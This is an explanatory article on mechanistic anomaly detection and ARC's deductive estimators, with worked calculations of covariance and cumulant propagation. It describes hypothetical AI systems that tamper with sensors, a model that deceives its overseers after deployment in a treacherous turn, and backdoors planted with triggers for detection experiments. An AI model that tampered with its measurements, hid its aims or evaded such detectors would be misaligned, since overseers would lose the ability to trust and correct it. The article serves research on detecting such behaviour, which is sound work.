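# Mechanistic anomaly detection with deductive estimators

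## What mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a research problem in AI safety. The aim is to flag inputs on which a neural network reaches an ordinary-looking output by an unusual internal process. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the problem in 2022. The standard example is a diamond in a vault.

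*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the vault a year earlier. An AI system guards the diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The system contains a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may keep the diamond on its pedestal, while another with the same predicted footage may let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. TheSecond sequence is an example of sensor tampering, in which the measurements look good even though the situation they are meant to measure is not good.

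Extra cameras help only up to a point. Christiano and his co-authors object that a sophisticated enough plan could defeat every camera, and that nobody should want to own a system that keeps searching for ways around its owner's sensors. They see more promise in the predictor itself. To forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, so it contains information that the footage leaves out.

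The obvious way to extract it is to train a "reporter", an additional output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations two different reporters agree. One translates the network's internal picture of events into words. The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe, so it reports that the diamond is safe when the footage has been tampered with. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suggested looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent, since the reason would differ between the two reporters. They said this was probably the approach they were most excited about, though they could not say what a "reason" was. Within a year, ARC was working almost entirely on this approach.

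### The formal problem

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network's activations, the values its internal units take, change with the input. A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour shows how it arises from the weights and the properties of the inputs. Saying that training rewarded the behaviour is a different kind of explanation, and it doesn't help distinguish one input from another.

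Paul Christiano applied this to the vault in November 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) Suppose that in all the training footage the diamond looks stable because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that does not change. Now a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture is the same, but the explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did change. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the fake were a replica correct down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay put because they are stable under small disturbances, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. He concludes that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, one can plausibly define whatever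 happened as not stealing it. The method would then need no separate definition of theft.

Let *f* be a function that takes an input, runs the AI model on it, and returns a number measuring some property of the model's output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let *D* be a data set on which *f* varies naturally around its mean, E[*f*]. Given a new input *x\**, mechanistic anomaly detection tries to determine how much of the deviation *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new reasons.

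A network can produce the same output for the usual reason or for a different one, as a made-up example shows. Let *f* = *s* + *t*, where *s* is 1 if the network's computation runs through a diamond on its pedestal, and *t* is 1 if it runs through a doctored camera; otherwise each is 0. In *D* the thief sometimes wins but never touches the camera, so *s* is 1 on 80% of the inputs, *t* is always 0, and E[*f*] = 0.8. On the new input *f* is 1, which is 0.2 above the mean. If the diamond is really there, *s* contributes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and *t* contributes nothing, so the usual reason accounts for the whole deviation. If the thief has taken the diamond and doctored the camera, *s* contributes 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and *t* contributes 1, which again gives a total of 0.2.

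A real network does not come as a sum of two labelled terms, so ARC wants to use an explanation of the network to decompose it. It hopes to do this with deductive estimators, which are procedures that calculate from a network's weights how its activations and outputs should behave.

Later statements of the problem keep the same idea but differ in the details. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), an input is a mechanistic anomaly if the model gets a low loss (a low error score) on it for a different reason than it gets a low average loss on *D*. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) starts instead from a network with a high average reward. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) consider a defender who receives a trained network but does not know how it was trained or on what data. The defender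 has a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and must decide whether a new output arises from mechanisms consistent with that set or from mechanisms absent from it.

The answer is an amount in Christiano's version and a yes or no in the version by Keenan and colleagues. All of the versions leave the word "reason" or "mechanism" undefined. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), speaking for himself, writes that nobody has yet turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

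### Odd inputs and odd mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for outliers, inputs so unlike the rest that a different process may have produced them. Christiano wants to find inputs that *f* handles in an unusual way. An input can have either property without the other, as the vault example shows.

| Input | Mechanism | Example | Detector of unusual inputs | Mechanistic detector, if it works |
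|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | A routine plan locks the doors and the diamond stays | Passes it | Passes it |
| Odd | Ordinary | The vault has new red lighting; the diamond stays and the camera films it as before | Flags it | Passes it |
| Ordinary | Odd | A routine-looking plan reads one memory location over and over, which corrupts the camera's data | Passes it | Flags it |
| Odd | Odd | A thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens | Flags it | Flags it |

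A detector that looks only at inputs raises a false alarm over the red lighting and misses the theft carried out through the memory. The memory trick is a variant of one in the 2021 report, where a person can see the repeated reads but has no idea what they are for. The predictor could help that person where more scrutiny of the plan would not, because it has to account for the effect of the reads to forecast the footage.

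The second row of the table is harder than its example suggests. Red lighting is new but harmless, and it leaves the causal path from the diamond to the camera unchanged. If the system stops a thief with a defence that never occurred in the training data, the diamond is safe but the mechanism is new. It is disputed whether any detector could accept this case as normal and still flag the photograph.

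Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, restates the aim for readers who do not share ARC's theoretical programme. He starts from the goal of building AI systems that never do anything very bad, and relaxes it twice. The first relaxation is to settle for flagging bad outputs as they appear. The second is to flag outputs that were produced for unusual reasons, whether or not they are bad. Many of these outputs will be harmless, but with the right notion of "unusual reasons", every bad output might be among them.

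Jenner also distinguishes the problem from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms what the parts of a network compute. A detector only has to flag that an unfamiliar mechanism is active, so that people or other tools can examine the case. It need not produce an explanation a person can understand. This may be far less work than fully reverse-engineering a large network, which Keenan and colleagues consider intractable at present.

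A detector that is only required to catch anomalies may also flag normal inputs, which are called false positives. Researchers commonly summarise how well a detector separates anomalous inputs from normal ones with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen anomalous input higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, but their rarity matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a detector flags 90% of anomalous inputs and 1% of normal ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher. Among a million inputs with ten anomalies, it will catch nine of the ten, but it will also flag roughly 10,000 normal inputs that somebody has to check.

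### What a detector would be for

The first use is detecting sensor tampering. The vault represents any case in which people judge an AI system's work by measurements the system can influence. If a detector could tell whether the diamond is really there or the camera has been tampered with, the system could keep searching for clever plans, and its owners could discard the ones that involve tampering.

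The second use concerns a model that behaves well only during training. Christiano imagines a video predictor whose real goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. During training, it predicts accurately because that is its best way to survive. Once deployed, it gives deliberately wrong answers when they would help start a robot rebellion. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, calls this a treacherous turn. Testing before deployment may not reveal it, because the model does everything right in training and because testers may need on the order of 1/*p* samples to estimate the frequency of a behaviour that occurs with probability *p*. A fault that appears on one input in ten million can go undetected in a million tests.

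The paperclip model may well use the same parts of the network before and after the turn, so Christiano focuses on why its answers vary. On the training data, they vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After the turn, they vary with what serves the plan. A detector that distinguished these causes could flag the first dishonest answer, and the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that example. Christiano notes that this would not be enough if a temporary shutdown itself caused a catastrophe, or if people were unable to judge the flagged example.

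Existing detectors find some of the faults that researchers plant in models, but nobody can yet tell from a large model's activations that it has failed when the fault wasn't planted. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that when a model fails, "we have no way to look at its activations" and tell that something has gone wrong, which is too strong a claim for planted faults.

### The test tasks

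Christiano's post also proposed experiments, arguing that existing models already pose hard anomaly-detection problems but not yet hard versions of the vault problem. The cleanest experiment uses a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The experimenter simultaneously trains *f* to do some task on a clean data set *D* and to output large numbers on a second data set *D\**, while affecting its behaviour on clean inputs as little as possible. The detector then has to pick out the inputs on which *f* is large because of the backdoor.

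Keenan and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. The classifier may answer "airplane" because the picture has the features of an airplane, or because somebody has added a small checkerboard pattern that its makers trained it to label "airplane". The experimenter knows which pictures carry the checkerboard, so scoring a detector is easy, and Christiano points out that very small networks are enough for the experiment. The task becomes much harder if the defender must commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. If the defender reliably won under those rules, Christiano would count it as real evidence that people can tell mechanisms apart.

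Attack detection is a different task from finding a backdoor in a model "at rest". Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, for instance, received a model and had to say whether it contained a backdoor, or construct an input that triggered it. They had to search all possible inputs for a trigger while the backdoor was inactive. In attack detection, the input already contains the trigger and the backdoor mechanism is running, so the detector only has to recognise that mechanism as foreign. Christiano expected this to be "radically easier". The advantage is realistic because a monitor on a deployed system sees each input as it arrives.

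Backdoors are limited as evidence because someone has inserted them, usually as a separate mechanism with little connection to the rest of what the network does. Researchers use them because they cannot reliably obtain models that become deceptive on their own. Keenan and colleagues write that success at detecting backdoors "may ultimately" carry over to detecting such models.

Christiano therefore also suggested natural cases, in which a language model produces the same behaviour by two mechanisms that nobody planted. For example, a model may write a character who answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model lacks the answer or because it has the answer and treats the character as ignorant or lying. Or a model may say that at least one of two statements is true, relying on either the first or the second. The detector is given many examples of one mechanism and must flag cases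 where the other is at work. These cases resemble the real problem more closely than a checkerboard does, but they are harder to score, because the experimenter must first establish by some other means which mechanism was at work. With a backdoor, the experimenter knows this by construction.

The remaining proposals are miniature vaults. In one, a robot moves around a grid that contains walls, rocks of various colours and weights, and a diamond on a pressure plate with two cameras pointed at it. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict what the cameras and the plate will register. The detector must distinguish cases where the diamond stayed in place from cases where there is a diamond-coloured object in front of each camera and a rock of the right weight on the plate.

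Another proposal uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps, and two sensors sit 50 cells apart along the diagonal. In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has passed both. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. A third proposal involves a program that recognises squares in computer-drawn images but sometimes fires because four unrelated lines happen to fall in the right places.

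Christiano expected that simply training a classifier on labelled examples of both cases would solve these worlds. They become interesting when the detector has examples of only the normal case, and he thought it fairly likely that a method that worked under this restriction would carry over to harder problems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to handle all of these tasks by judging each input against a deductive explanation of the network's normal behaviour. However, the ARC researcher quoted above now lists detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is mostly on the back burner. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and others prefer to learn normal behaviour from samples. They record the network's activations on trusted inputs and flag any input whose activations depart from those. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts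 in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that "the usual reason" is well enough defined for any detector to target.

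## How a deductive estimator computes expected activations

A detector compares the activations or outputs on each new input with their expected values. Averaging over sampled runs and calculating from the weights can give very different estimates of those values, even for something much simpler than a neural network.

### Deduction and induction

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), a Harvard undergraduate thesis written mostly at ARC, considers a circuit *C* that takes in *n* bits and outputs 0 or 1. The task is to estimate the share of the 2ⁿ possible inputs on which *C* outputs 1, given its outputs *y*₁, …, *y*₁₀₀ on 100 different inputs.

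A sampling-based estimate is the average of the 100 outputs. It assumes that the inputs nobody has tried behave like the ones somebody has. A deductive estimate begins with a guess of ½ for every input, because nothing yet favours 0 or 1, and changes the guess only for the 100 inputs whose outputs are now known:

(½ · (2ⁿ − 100) + *y*₁ + … + *y*₁₀₀) / 2ⁿ

Suppose that *n* is 20 and all 100 outputs are 1. The sampling-based estimate is 1. The deductive estimate is about 0.50005, because 100 inputs are a tiny fraction of the roughly one million possible inputs. If *n* were 7, there would be only 128 possible inputs, and the deductive estimate would be 0.89.

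The sampling-based estimate is a much better prediction here, because a circuit that outputs 1 on half its inputs would almost never produce a hundred ones in a row. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, accept this, and say that a long run of identical outputs is more convincing than a heuristic calculation because it leaves no room for an overlooked consideration. They object that sampling leaves the result unexplained, since it doesn't identify what in the circuit's structure makes it output 1. The average would be the same if a cryptographer had scrambled the circuit so thoroughly that nobody could read it.

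They distinguish deduction from induction by the direction of reasoning. A circuit's definition implies structural facts about it, which determine its outputs on particular inputs, and deduction follows this order. In induction, one observes some outputs, infers that an unidentified structural fact must explain them, and uses that inference to predict the other outputs.

Randomness does not distinguish deductive estimators from sampling-based ones. Wu points out that a sampling procedure can pick its inputs with a fixed formula that only looks random. The procedure is then deterministic, but it still generalises from the cases it has tried. A deductive estimator, meanwhile, may choose at random which cases to examine. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center illustrates this with the Liouville function, which is +1 for a whole number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for one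 with an odd number. Suppose we want to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, and we add up its values at *m* of them picked at random. The sampling-based estimate divides this sum by *m*. The deductive estimate divides it by 2³⁰, which amounts to counting every unexamined number as 0, the midpoint between +1 and −1.

The same researcher concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its current word for these estimates. The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, and it applies to the parts of a model as well as the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, one cannot conclude that they do so in general without deriving the correlation from the weights.

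An estimate can follow the rule and still be poor. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that chooses between ten numbers. Before any analysis, one might put its accuracy at 10%, which is a legitimate but very crude mechanistic estimate. Listing the output of *C* on all 2ⁿ inputs gives an exact estimate, which Christiano et al. accept as deductive but consider a bad explanation. If *C* outputs 1 everywhere, the list replaces one surprising fact with 2ⁿ separate ones. A useful deductive estimator needs to reach a reasonable answer from far fewer facts.

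### The presumption of independence

The estimator's main tool is a default rule called the presumption of independence. When nothing is known about how *X* and *Y* are related, the estimator approximates the average of their product by multiplying their averages, so E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] · E[*Y*]. It drops this presumption once someone points out a correlation.

Christiano and colleagues take their main illustration from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but the number of pairs up to a large number *N* is easy to estimate. A random number in that range is prime with probability roughly 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln *N*)², so there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs, which grows without limit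 as *N* grows.

The two events are in fact related, and each relation that somebody notices changes the estimate:

- A prime *x* above 2 is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd too. This doubles its chance of being prime and multiplies the estimate by 2.
- A prime *x* above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. In the first case 3 divides *x* + 2. The chance that *x* + 2 escapes division by 3 is therefore ½, where a random number has a chance of ⅔. The factor falls to 1.5.
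- The same argument for 5 lowers the factor to about 1.41, and larger primes make smaller and smaller changes.

When all primes are included, the factor is about 1.32, so the final estimate is about 30% higher than the first. It appears to match actual counts, although a proof is probably very far off.

Some corrections are much larger. The first step of the argument also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 1, even though one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, the presumption of independence predicts with probability 1 that a solution in positive whole numbers exists. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a closer analysis shows that every large solution must arise in this way from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The probabilities in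 such an argument cover bad luck but not the chance that somebody has overlooked a connection.

Wu's example of counting completed Sudoku grids shows how far off a first estimate can be. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill 81 cells with digits. Treating the 27 rules (one for each row, column and 3 × 3 box) as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, which must be wrong because valid grids exist. Starting from grids in which all nine boxes are correct, and treating the rows and columns as independent, gives 15,218. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. These estimates miss connections between the rules. For example, in a band of three correct boxes, if two of the rows are correct, the third must be too. In this setting, an explanation is a collection of such facts.

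Mathematicians and physicists have long used heuristic arguments like this. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites examples about Fermat's last theorem, random logic puzzles and the frequencies of patterns in the Game of Life. Each relies on somebody's judgement about which connections matter, but ARC wants a single procedure that works for every case.

### The estimator G

The deductive estimator G is a hypothetical procedure that takes a mathematically defined quantity *X* and a set of explanations π₁, …, πₘ, and returns a best guess for *X*, written G(*X* | π₁, …, πₘ). The closest existing thing is a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proof that someone supplies. G would likewise rely on others to find the explanations, but it would always return a number, even with no explanations.

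In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, *X* is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no further information, G should estimate each digit as 4.5 and return 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 should raise the total to 90.5 and leave the other nineteen digit estimates unchanged. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4 then lowers the total to 90. Given proofs of all twenty digits, G returns the exact sum, 78.

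The 2022 paper lists six properties that G should have:

1. For a known constant, G returns that constant.
2. Estimates add up: G's estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times its estimate of *X* plus *b* times its estimate of *Y*.
3. G respects proofs. Given a proof that *X* is at least 0, it never returns a negative estimate of *X*, whatever other explanations it receives.
4. An irrelevant explanation changes nothing.
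5. Repeating or reordering explanations changes nothing.
6. If no explanation relates *X* to *Y*, the estimate of *XY* is the product of the two separate estimates.

The list deliberately omits any guarantee that more explanations improve the estimate. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and G's first estimate of *A* + *B* + *C* is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone can usually make the estimate worse on purpose by choosing which explanations to supply.

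G does not yet exist, and its specification is incomplete. The fourth and sixth properties depend on what it means for an explanation to be irrelevant or to relate two quantities, and neither idea has a formal definition yet. Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and did not claim that having all six would make an estimator reasonable.

The 2024 paper tried to add a sharper requirement, that G should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of it concerns a large set of explanations Π and a smaller set Π′ contained in it:

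G( G(*X* | Π) | Π′ ) = G(*X* | Π′)

Someone who has seen only the smaller set should expect the estimate based on the larger set to equal their current estimate. If they expect a different value, they should revise their estimate now. In the digit example, before seeing the proof about √101, the best guess for the estimate after seeing it is still 90.

This requirement has two problems. A badly designed G could meet it by treating every expression of the form G(…) as a special case, which would make the requirement meaningless. G will also probably be a complicated algorithm, which makes it hard to reason about its estimates of its own output. The paper therefore also examines a more concrete requirement, that an estimator's errors over a known distribution of problems be uncorrelated with certain chosen predictors. But for one basic problem, estimating the expected product of several correlated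 Gaussian variables, it proves that computing an accurate linear estimator, the simplest kind, is #P-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large class of counting problems widely thought intractable. Wu concluded in 2025 that there was still no satisfactory list of requirements for G, let alone a construction. Because nobody can run G on a network, existing deductive estimates come from narrower procedures.

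### Carrying a distribution through the layers

Wu calls one family of such procedures Deduction-Projection Estimators. They suit computations that proceed in stages, as a neural network does. The input has a known probability distribution, and each layer turns the distribution of its inputs into a distribution of activations. Following these distributions exactly would give the expected output exactly, but their shapes soon become too complicated to write down. The procedure therefore has two alternating steps:

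1. **Deduction.** Work out exactly what the layer does to the current distribution.
2. **Projection.** Replace the result with the closest member of a simple family of distributions.

At the last layer, the estimator reads off the mean. The second step is the only approximation, so the answer would be exact without it. The calculation uses no separate explanation π. Wu suggests that the choice of the simple family serves as the explanation, since it fixes in advance which features of the activations the estimate will keep.

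In covariance propagation, the simple family is the multivariate Gaussians. A vector of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ fully describe each Gaussian, where Σ records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. The closest Gaussian has the same means and covariances as the exact result, so the deduction step only has to compute these.

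For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix *A* and adds a vector *b*, this is easy:

new mean = *A*μ + *b*, new covariance = *A*Σ*A*ᵀ

No approximation is needed, because a linear layer turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear step between linear layers. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. If *z* is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

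E[ReLU(*z*)] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*t*) is the area under it to the left of *t*. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(*z*) with μ = −10 and σ = 1. The formula gives an average activation of about 7.5 × 10⁻²⁵. Any feasible number of samples would contain nothing but zeros.

There is a similar formula for the average of the square:

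E[ReLU(*z*)²] = (μ² + σ²) · Φ(μ/σ) + μσ · φ(μ/σ)

Subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the square gives the variance. The covariance between two units after a ReLU is harder to compute, because it requires the average of ReLU(*z*₁) · ReLU(*z*₂). This product is nonzero only when both inputs are positive, so the calculation depends on the probability that two correlated Gaussians both exceed given values, which has no closed formula in general.

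Wu considers two ways round this. One is to compute the two-variable average numerically. The other is to apply the ReLU to one unit at a time and project back to a Gaussian after each unit. Each step then needs only the average of ReLU(*z*₁) · *z*₂, which follows from the formulas above once *z*₂ is written as a multiple of *z*₁ plus a remainder independent of *z*₁. Wu prefers the numerical method, even if it uses random sampling. He argues that a two-variable problem is small enough to cover thoroughly, so sampling requires little of the generalisation that makes it suspect in a large network.

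The method is older than ARC's programme. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, trace the formulas for means and variances back to work by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999. (The first author here is Wilson Wu. The thesis is by Gabriel Wu.)

### A two-layer example

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent standard normals, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes

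*z*₁ = *x*₁, *z*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2, *h*₁ = ReLU(*z*₁), *h*₂ = ReLU(*z*₂)

and the output is ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂). What is its average?

The linear step is exact. Both *z*₁ and *z*₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 1/√2, or 0.707, because they share *x*₁.

Next comes the first ReLU. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula for the mean reduces to φ(0), so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each have a mean of 0.399. The average square is ½, so each has a variance of 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. When both means are 0, the average of the product happens to have an exact formula. For a correlation ρ between *z*₁ and *z*₂,

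E[*h*₁*h*₂] = ( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ · (π − arccos ρ) ) / 2π

With ρ = 0.707 this is 0.378. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.159, leaves a covariance of 0.219.

In the projection step, covariance propagation replaces the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. The true pair is not Gaussian, since neither number can be negative. After the replacement, *h*₁ − *h*₂ is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.219, which is 0.245 when computed from unrounded values. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.495, and the formula for the mean after a ReLU gives 0.495 × 0.399 = 0.197.

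The true average is 0.153, so the estimate is about 29% too high. The variance of *h*₁ − *h*₂ is correct, so the error comes from the shape of the distribution. On 3/8 of all inputs, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are both negative, so both units are 0 and their difference is exactly 0, a value a Gaussian almost never takes. To have the same variance despite these zeros, the real difference must take large values more often than the Gaussian does. Squaring gives those large values extra weight in the variance but not in the average after a ReLU, so a Gaussian with the same variance has too high an average.

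In the same network, treating *h*₁ and *h*₂ as uncorrelated gives their difference a variance of 0.682 and an estimated output of 0.329, more than twice the true value. Including their covariance removes three quarters of that error. Wu's unit-by-unit method removes less of it, because each of the two ReLUs halves the original covariance of 0.707, giving 0.177 instead of the correct 0.219. The estimated output is then 0.229.

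### Cumulant propagation

The remaining error comes from features of the distribution that means and covariances do not capture. Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and his co-authors described in an appendix to the 2022 paper, tracks more of these features.

Cumulants are a sequence of quantities that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. The third-order cumulant of *X*, *Y* and *Z* is whatever remains of the average of their product after removing everything that the lower orders account for:

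κ(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = E[*XYZ*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*]E[*Z*] − Cov(*X*, *Y*)E[*Z*] − Cov(*X*, *Z*)E[*Y*] − Cov(*Y*, *Z*)E[*X*]

Every cumulant of a Gaussian from the third order up is 0, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian. They also extend the presumption of independence to larger groups of variables. The estimate takes the cumulant of a group to be 0 unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Covariance propagation applies this rule to every group of three or more variables.

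In the two-layer example, the distribution of *h*₁ − *h*₂ is symmetric around 0, so its third cumulant is 0. Its fourth cumulant is 0.138, compared with 0 for a Gaussian, because many of the differences are exactly 0 and a few are large. To first order, a fourth cumulant κ₄ changes the average after a ReLU by −κ₄ · φ(0) / (24σ³). Here that is −0.019, which lowers the estimate from 0.197 to 0.178 and removes a little over 40% of the error. The sixth cumulant changes the estimate by less than 0.001. A series of corrections to a smooth bell curve describes this distribution poorly because *h*₁ − *h*₂ is exactly 0 with probability 3/8.

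Expected activations are easier to estimate in wide networks, because each unit in the next layer adds up contributions from hundreds of units, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is usually close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues find that, in networks with random weights and *n* units in each layer, tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives a mean squared error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as *n* grows. In narrow networks, raising *K* can make the estimate worse.

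Their algorithm starts from the input distribution and updates the cumulants at each operation. A linear layer is again simple: each new cumulant is a weighted sum of old cumulants of the same order. For a ReLU or another nonlinear function, they expand the function into a series of polynomials suited to the Gaussian distribution (Hermite polynomials) and cut the series off after a few terms. For two Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance *c*, the series for the covariance after a ReLU begins

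*c*/4 + *c*²/(4π) + *c*⁴/(48π) + …

With *c* = 0.707, the first term is 0.177, the same as the unit-by-unit method gives. Two terms give 0.217, and the full series gives 0.219, as in the worked example.

Cutting the series short is accurate for a pair of different units but much less so for a unit paired with itself. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is typically small, so its higher powers are negligible. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which stays large however wide the network is. With *c* = 1, the first two terms give 0.330 instead of the correct variance, 0.341, an error more than five times as large as for the pair above. The 2026 algorithm therefore handles repeated units separately, and at second order it computes the variances of Gaussian inputs exactly. When the researchers removed this treatment, along with one extra summary number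 that the algorithm tracks when *K* is odd, the error no longer fell as the networks grew wider.

The computation required grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A layer with 256 units has about 33,000 second-order cumulants and about 183 million fourth-order ones. The 2022 paper suggests tracking cumulants only for selected groups of units and setting all others to 0. An explanation π is then the list of groups whose joint behaviour matters.

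Gaps in the list can produce impossible estimates. Take three quantities *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where *X* and *Y* have covariance 0.9 and so do *Y* and *Z*. If the list omits the covariance of *X* and *Z*, the calculation sets it to 0 and estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² at −1.2, though a square can never be negative. This violates respect for proofs, the third of the six properties listed for G and the only one that cumulant propagation lacks, according to the 2022 paper. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance would give a possible value, 0.42. Missing cumulants of higher order cause the same problem, and Christiano and his co-authors knew of no fix for those that avoids an exponential increase in computing time. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would hide the problem, but it would discard the information behind the estimate,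 and the estimate of a sum could then differ from the sum of the estimates.

The 2026 algorithm starts with Gaussian approximations and adds the lowest-order corrections, which is reasonable when the weights are random. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make a few specific cumulants of much higher order important, and a calculation that stops at third or fourth order would leave them out. ARC expects to need additional "advice" that identifies these cumulants and changes a little with each training step, but it does not yet have a method for producing it.

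## The case for flagging inputs that the explanation does not cover

An explanation of why a network usually behaves well can also be used to test new inputs. Suppose a deductive estimator can work out from a certain set of structural facts alone that the diamond will usually appear on camera. ARC wants to know whether the same facts explain why the diamond appears on camera for a particular new input. If they don't, some other part of the network's computation must be responsible for the picture.

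In his 2023 interview with Filan, Xu compares this to quality control. A factory may not know what a bad widget looks like, but it can measure its widgets and reject any that lie several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. ARC would similarly flag cases where a system's reasoning is unusual. Developers can check the results of the system's usual reasoning on the training data. Xu hopes that as long as the system keeps reasoning the same way, those checks will also be a reason to trust it in situations where nobody can judge the results.

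### The two-step test

Wu describes the test using a vault run by three networks. Given a situation *x*, such as an attempted robbery, a model *M* proposes a series of actions *M*(*x*). A predictor *P* uses the situation and the actions to predict the picture that the camera will take at the end of the day. A reward model *R* outputs 1 if the picture appears to contain a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. Wu assumes for simplicity that *P* and *R* are reliable. *M* consistently earns a reward of 1 on a distribution *D* of situations that people understand well enough to be confident that the diamond really stays in the vault.

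Then a new situation *x\** arrives, a robbery scheme too complicated for anyone to follow. *M* proposes a cryptic series of actions, and the predicted picture shows a diamond. Before anyone carries out the actions, Wu would take two steps:

1. Search for an explanation π that leads G to expect a high reward on *D*, so that G( E[*R*(*P*(*x*, *M*(*x*)))] | π ) ≈ 1, where the average runs over situations *x* from *D*.
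2. Give G the same π and ask for its estimate on the new situation, G( *R*(*P*(*x\**, *M*(*x\**))) | π ).

If the second estimate is also close to 1, the actions count as safe. Otherwise the test flags them, and nobody carries them out.

Running the three networks gives the actual reward on *x\**, which is already known to be high. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, explains that the estimate is useful because it shows whether the things that make *M* do well on *D* are enough to produce that high reward. A gap between the estimate and the actual reward is the warning sign.

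Suppose *M*'s actions put a cardboard cutout of the diamond in front of the camera and let the robbers take the real one. An explanation of the normal pictures would derive the pixels from the light that the diamond reflects, and would include nothing about cutouts. Nothing in that explanation would imply that the pixels form a diamond on *x\**, so G's estimate should be well below 1.

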